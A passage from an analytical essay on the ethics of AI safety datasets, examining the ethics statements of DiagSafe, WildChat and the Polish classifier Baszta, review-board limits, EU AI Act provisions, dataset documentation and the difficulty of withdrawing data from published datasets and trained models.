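Redacted conversations can become more "readily" identifiable over time, as AI agents get better at working out who wrote them. HHS requires federal agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. But a dataset that a board cleared in 2023 stays online regardless of what the agencies later decide.

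Boards also have limited power over misuse. Under the Justice Department's version of the rule on eCFR, a board shouldn't consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A board could reasonably count the misuse of published jailbreaks among those effects and ignore it. SACHRP, an advisory committee to the health department, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards try to reduce risks to living people who don't meet the definition of a human subject. That would include labellers and the relatives whom users mention, but boards don't have to follow the advice.

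Many projects never go before a review board, so the researchers' own ethics statement may be the only account of how they dealt with these risks. The statements for DiagSafe, WildChat and Baszta rely on three different defences.

### DiagSafe: the prompts are synthetic

*Beyond Binary Labels* presents the Tencent team's benchmark, DiagSafe. In the ethics statement, the researchers write that they used no real user queries, private conversations or personal data. Readers can partly check this in the appendices, which include the instructions given to the generating model. Those instructions contain a harm category and no user's words. However, the 1,088 prompts that hide a harmful request in a writing task also borrow from EIFBench, an outside collection of complex instructions. The ethics statement doesn't cover where EIFBench's text came from, so readers would have to consult EIFBench's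 documentation.

The researchers also write that the prompts don't refer to real, identifiable people, organisations or events. This is harder to believe, because their instructions told the model to "name entities directly where relevant" and the policy categories include defamation and the denial of atrocities. A prompt that asks a model to deny an atrocity will usually name a real one. The experts who reviewed 336 prompts judged whether each was harmful, but their guidelines didn't ask them to look for real names. Anyone with the files could check the claim in a day or two by running a program that finds names in all 3,489 prompts and looking up the results.

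Six of the 84 categories concern privacy. The researchers describe their examples of personal information as synthetic and "non-functional", but a model may generate a phone number that somebody uses. Some countries reserve certain numbers for fiction, and a dataset builder who used only those could show that the numbers wouldn't reach anyone.

A reader can easily check that the licence restricts use to research, but not whether people obey it. The ethics statement also doesn't mention the three experts who read the prompts and answers, although the categories include sexual content about children. A reader would need to know how much of that material each expert read, and whether they could refuse to read it.

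### WildChat: the users agreed, and software removed their details

Zhao and colleagues include screenshots of both consent screens in their paper on WildChat, so readers can judge the wording. The screenshots don't show how many users understood it, which a short survey right after they clicked could have measured.

They also name their redaction tools and list ten languages in which the tools removed personal details, though the dataset contains 68. They don't report how many details the tools missed. Mireshghallah and colleagues later provided some evidence of this by running a second detector on the English conversations. A better check would have people mark every personal detail in a random sample from each language, then count how many the tools had caught.

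Zhao and colleagues write in their ethics section that it is "not feasible to trace any conversation back to an individual user". Earlier in the paper, they acknowledge that researchers could link one user's conversations through the hashed addresses and browser details. To test the claim, someone with permission needed to try to identify users, and any such test from 2024 would be out of date by now.

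The legal team at the Allen Institute for AI, which published WildChat, reviewed each release. That is better than no review, but the lawyers worked for the publisher, and readers can't check their conclusions without a published report. The paper doesn't mention an ethics board, which is surprising because Zhao and colleagues thank DARPA, the US military's research agency, for funding. Federally supported projects fall under the Common Rule if they involve human subjects, and WildChat's researchers collected conversations and IP addresses directly from living people. A board may have considered the project and found it exempt, but readers would know only if the paper had named the board and reported its decision.

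Board approval wouldn't have settled everything, of course. A board approved ShareChat, whose users had agreed to much less.

### Baszta: European law allows it

Górski and colleagues describe their Polish classifier, Baszta, in a report dated 31 August 2026. They argue that building a safety classifier from synthetic harmful prompts, with documented governance, is consistent with Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act.

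The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had already deleted Article 10(5) and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, the change took effect on 27 July, five weeks before the date on the Baszta report. The mistake matters little because the new article keeps the old conditions. Neither version has much to do with synthetic prompts, which is a bigger problem.

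Both versions are exceptions to the GDPR's strict rules on sensitive data. The EU AI Act's *Article 10* requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias (van Bekkum, 2024, *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*). Sometimes they can't do that without sensitive data. For example, a company can't find out whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants more often unless it knows which applicants are disabled. The exception lets the company use that information if it meets every condition.

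| Condition | Baszta's synthetic prompts | Real posts about self-harm in its training data |
|---|---|---|
| **The data is sensitive and about real people** | Not if the prompts are fully invented | Yes, if someone could identify the authors |
| **The developer needs it to find or correct bias** | The stated aim was to recognise harmful commands | The stated aim was to have more training examples |
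| **Synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't work** | They are synthetic data | The ethics paragraph doesn't address this |
| **No other party can access it** | Kept in controlled storage | Copied from a corpus that others also hold |
| **The developer deletes it once the bias is corrected** | No deletion date given | No deletion date given |

Under the third condition, a developer has to rule out synthetic data before using the exception. The argument is therefore backwards, since Baszta's synthetic prompts are a reason not to need the exception. Górski and colleagues claim only that their work is "consistent" with the article, which is true only because the article doesn't restrict invented prompts.

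The old article also probably did not apply to a safety classifier, because it covered only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or policing, or because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws. A filter for an ordinary chatbot fits neither description.

The Act's term "safety component" could cause confusion when applied to a classifier that detects suicidal messages. The European Union's definition now includes components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, as this classifier is, but only if they belong to a regulated product. The classifier might therefore count inside a medical device but not inside a general chatbot. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reported in July that the European Commission's guidelines on classifying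 such systems were still in draft.

Article 4a covers ordinary safety classifiers because it extends the exception to developers and users of AI systems that aren't high-risk. Suppose Górski and colleagues wanted to know whether Baszta wrongly flags more messages from gay people. If they couldn't find out using invented messages, they might be able to use real ones, under strict controls, and then delete them. But they couldn't publish the messages, because the article forbids access by other parties, a condition that no openly published dataset of sensitive personal data can meet.

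The ethics paragraph also concentrates on the synthetic texts, which are the least worrying part of the data and make up only 1,294 of the 26,248 training texts (4.9%). Much of the rest comes from public collections, including Polish cyberbullying data and translated Reddit posts about self-harm. A distinctive story can still be recognisable in translation. Górski and colleagues labelled nothing themselves, and relied partly on more than 60,000 labels that volunteers had supplied for an earlier Polish project. The paragraph covers neither the volunteers nor the people who wrote the posts.

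Górski and colleagues make other important claims that outsiders cannot check. They write that they produced no illegal material, and that the 171 sexual prompts they also labelled as crime are short and non-graphic. They keep the prompts private, which is sensible because the prompts concern child abuse and trafficking. An authorised outside reviewer could examine a sample and publish a short report without revealing the prompts.

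### Datasheets and dataset cards

Researchers choose which risks to discuss in an ethics statement, but a standard list of questions makes it harder to skip one. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed such a list in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet describing its tests and recommended uses. Their more than 50 questions cover everything from why a dataset was created to how it is maintained. They include whether an ethics board reviewed the collection, whether people consented, and whether they can later revoke that consent.

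Some conferences now require authors to answer questions about ethics. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has them complete a checklist that covers ethics approval, crowdworkers' pay and safeguards for data with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" if they explain why. In 2025 the NeurIPS datasets track also began to require a description of each dataset in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Software can check that the description is filled in but can't check whether it is accurate.

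Hugging Face's template for documenting datasets, called a dataset card, has a section on personal and sensitive information, but publishers can leave that section blank. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined 7,433 cards and found that every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Even in the cards for the top 100, advice on what to consider before using the data made up only 2.1% of the text. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2023) studied 100 popular datasets on four websites and found that information about how the data was collected and processed was often missing.

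These studies measure whether publishers answered the questions, which is easier than measuring whether the answers are correct. DiagSafe's claim that its prompts name no real people would count as a complete answer whether or not it is true.

The law sometimes requires similar information. Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and how they labelled the data. According to AKOS, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk. They will not cover most safety datasets, for the same reason that they probably do not cover Baszta.

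### Why withdrawal is hard

Suppose a man used WildChat's free chatbot in May 2023 to ask about his brother's drinking and now wants to withdraw the conversation. Zhao and colleagues joined the separate messages into 1,054,528 conversations, set aside 14,743 for a benchmark called WildBench, and published the rest. They also trained a model, WildLlama, on the conversations collected up to July 2023. The man's conversation may therefore be in the public dataset and may have influenced WildLlama. Other researchers have since copied WildChat prompts into their own collections.

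Deleting the record from the main dataset doesn't affect those copies. If 50 people have downloaded the file and each has a 90% chance of acting on a deletion request, the chance that all 50 do so is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even if each has a 99% chance, the chance that all 50 do so is only about 61%. The Tencent team has promised to remove any real personal information from later versions of DiagSafe, but this wouldn't remove it from copies people have already downloaded.

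Good redaction can make withdrawal harder, because it removes details that could help the man prove which conversation was his. Builders could avoid this by giving each contributor a random code when the conversation ends, and deleting the matching record if the contributor sends the code back. They could also wait a few months before publishing, because a record can still be fully withdrawn before anyone has downloaded the file.

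A trained model is harder to correct than a file, because no single part of it contains the man's conversation. Retraining the model without the conversation is certain to remove it, but is too expensive to do for every request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes dividing the training data into parts and training a separate model on each. With 20 parts, deleting a record means retraining roughly a twentieth of the system. But each model learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy, and developers have to choose this design before anyone asks to withdraw. Other methods adjust a finished model until it stops reproducing a record, but it is difficult to prove that no trace remains.

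Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete models it had developed using its customers' pictures. This can work when one company holds the data and the models, but it doesn't help with an open dataset, whose publisher may not know who has trained on it.

Dataset builders should state in the consent form when participants can no longer withdraw. They can keep a promise such as "You can ask us to delete your conversation until we publish on 1 March", even though it offers less than a general right to withdraw.

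### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer could ask for the following evidence before approving a dataset, or before relying on one that somebody else has published.

| Question | Document or measurement that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Where did each prompt come from? | A file listing the source, seed and generating model for every row |
| Who decided whether the project needed ethics review? | The board's dated decision, with the reason for any exemption |
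| What did contributors agree to? | Dated copies of the consent screens in every language offered, and results from a short test of users' understanding |
| How many personal details are left? | The share that redaction missed in a hand-marked random sample, by language |
| Do synthetic prompts name real people? | A search of all the prompts for names and phone numbers, with a hand check of the matches |
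| Could someone identify a contributor? | An authorised attempt to do so, with the date, tools and success rate |
| Which law permits any use of sensitive data? | A written legal assessment that cites the article currently in force |
| How accurate are the labels in each policy category? | Blind human labels for samples of both kept and rejected prompts |
| What did the work involve for labellers? | Hours spent on severe material per person, pay rates, and the number of refusals accepted |
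| What could a malicious reader gain? | The prompts' success rate against current products, and a list of what the builders withheld |
| Can people still withdraw? | A log of requests and response times, and a list of known copies and trained models |
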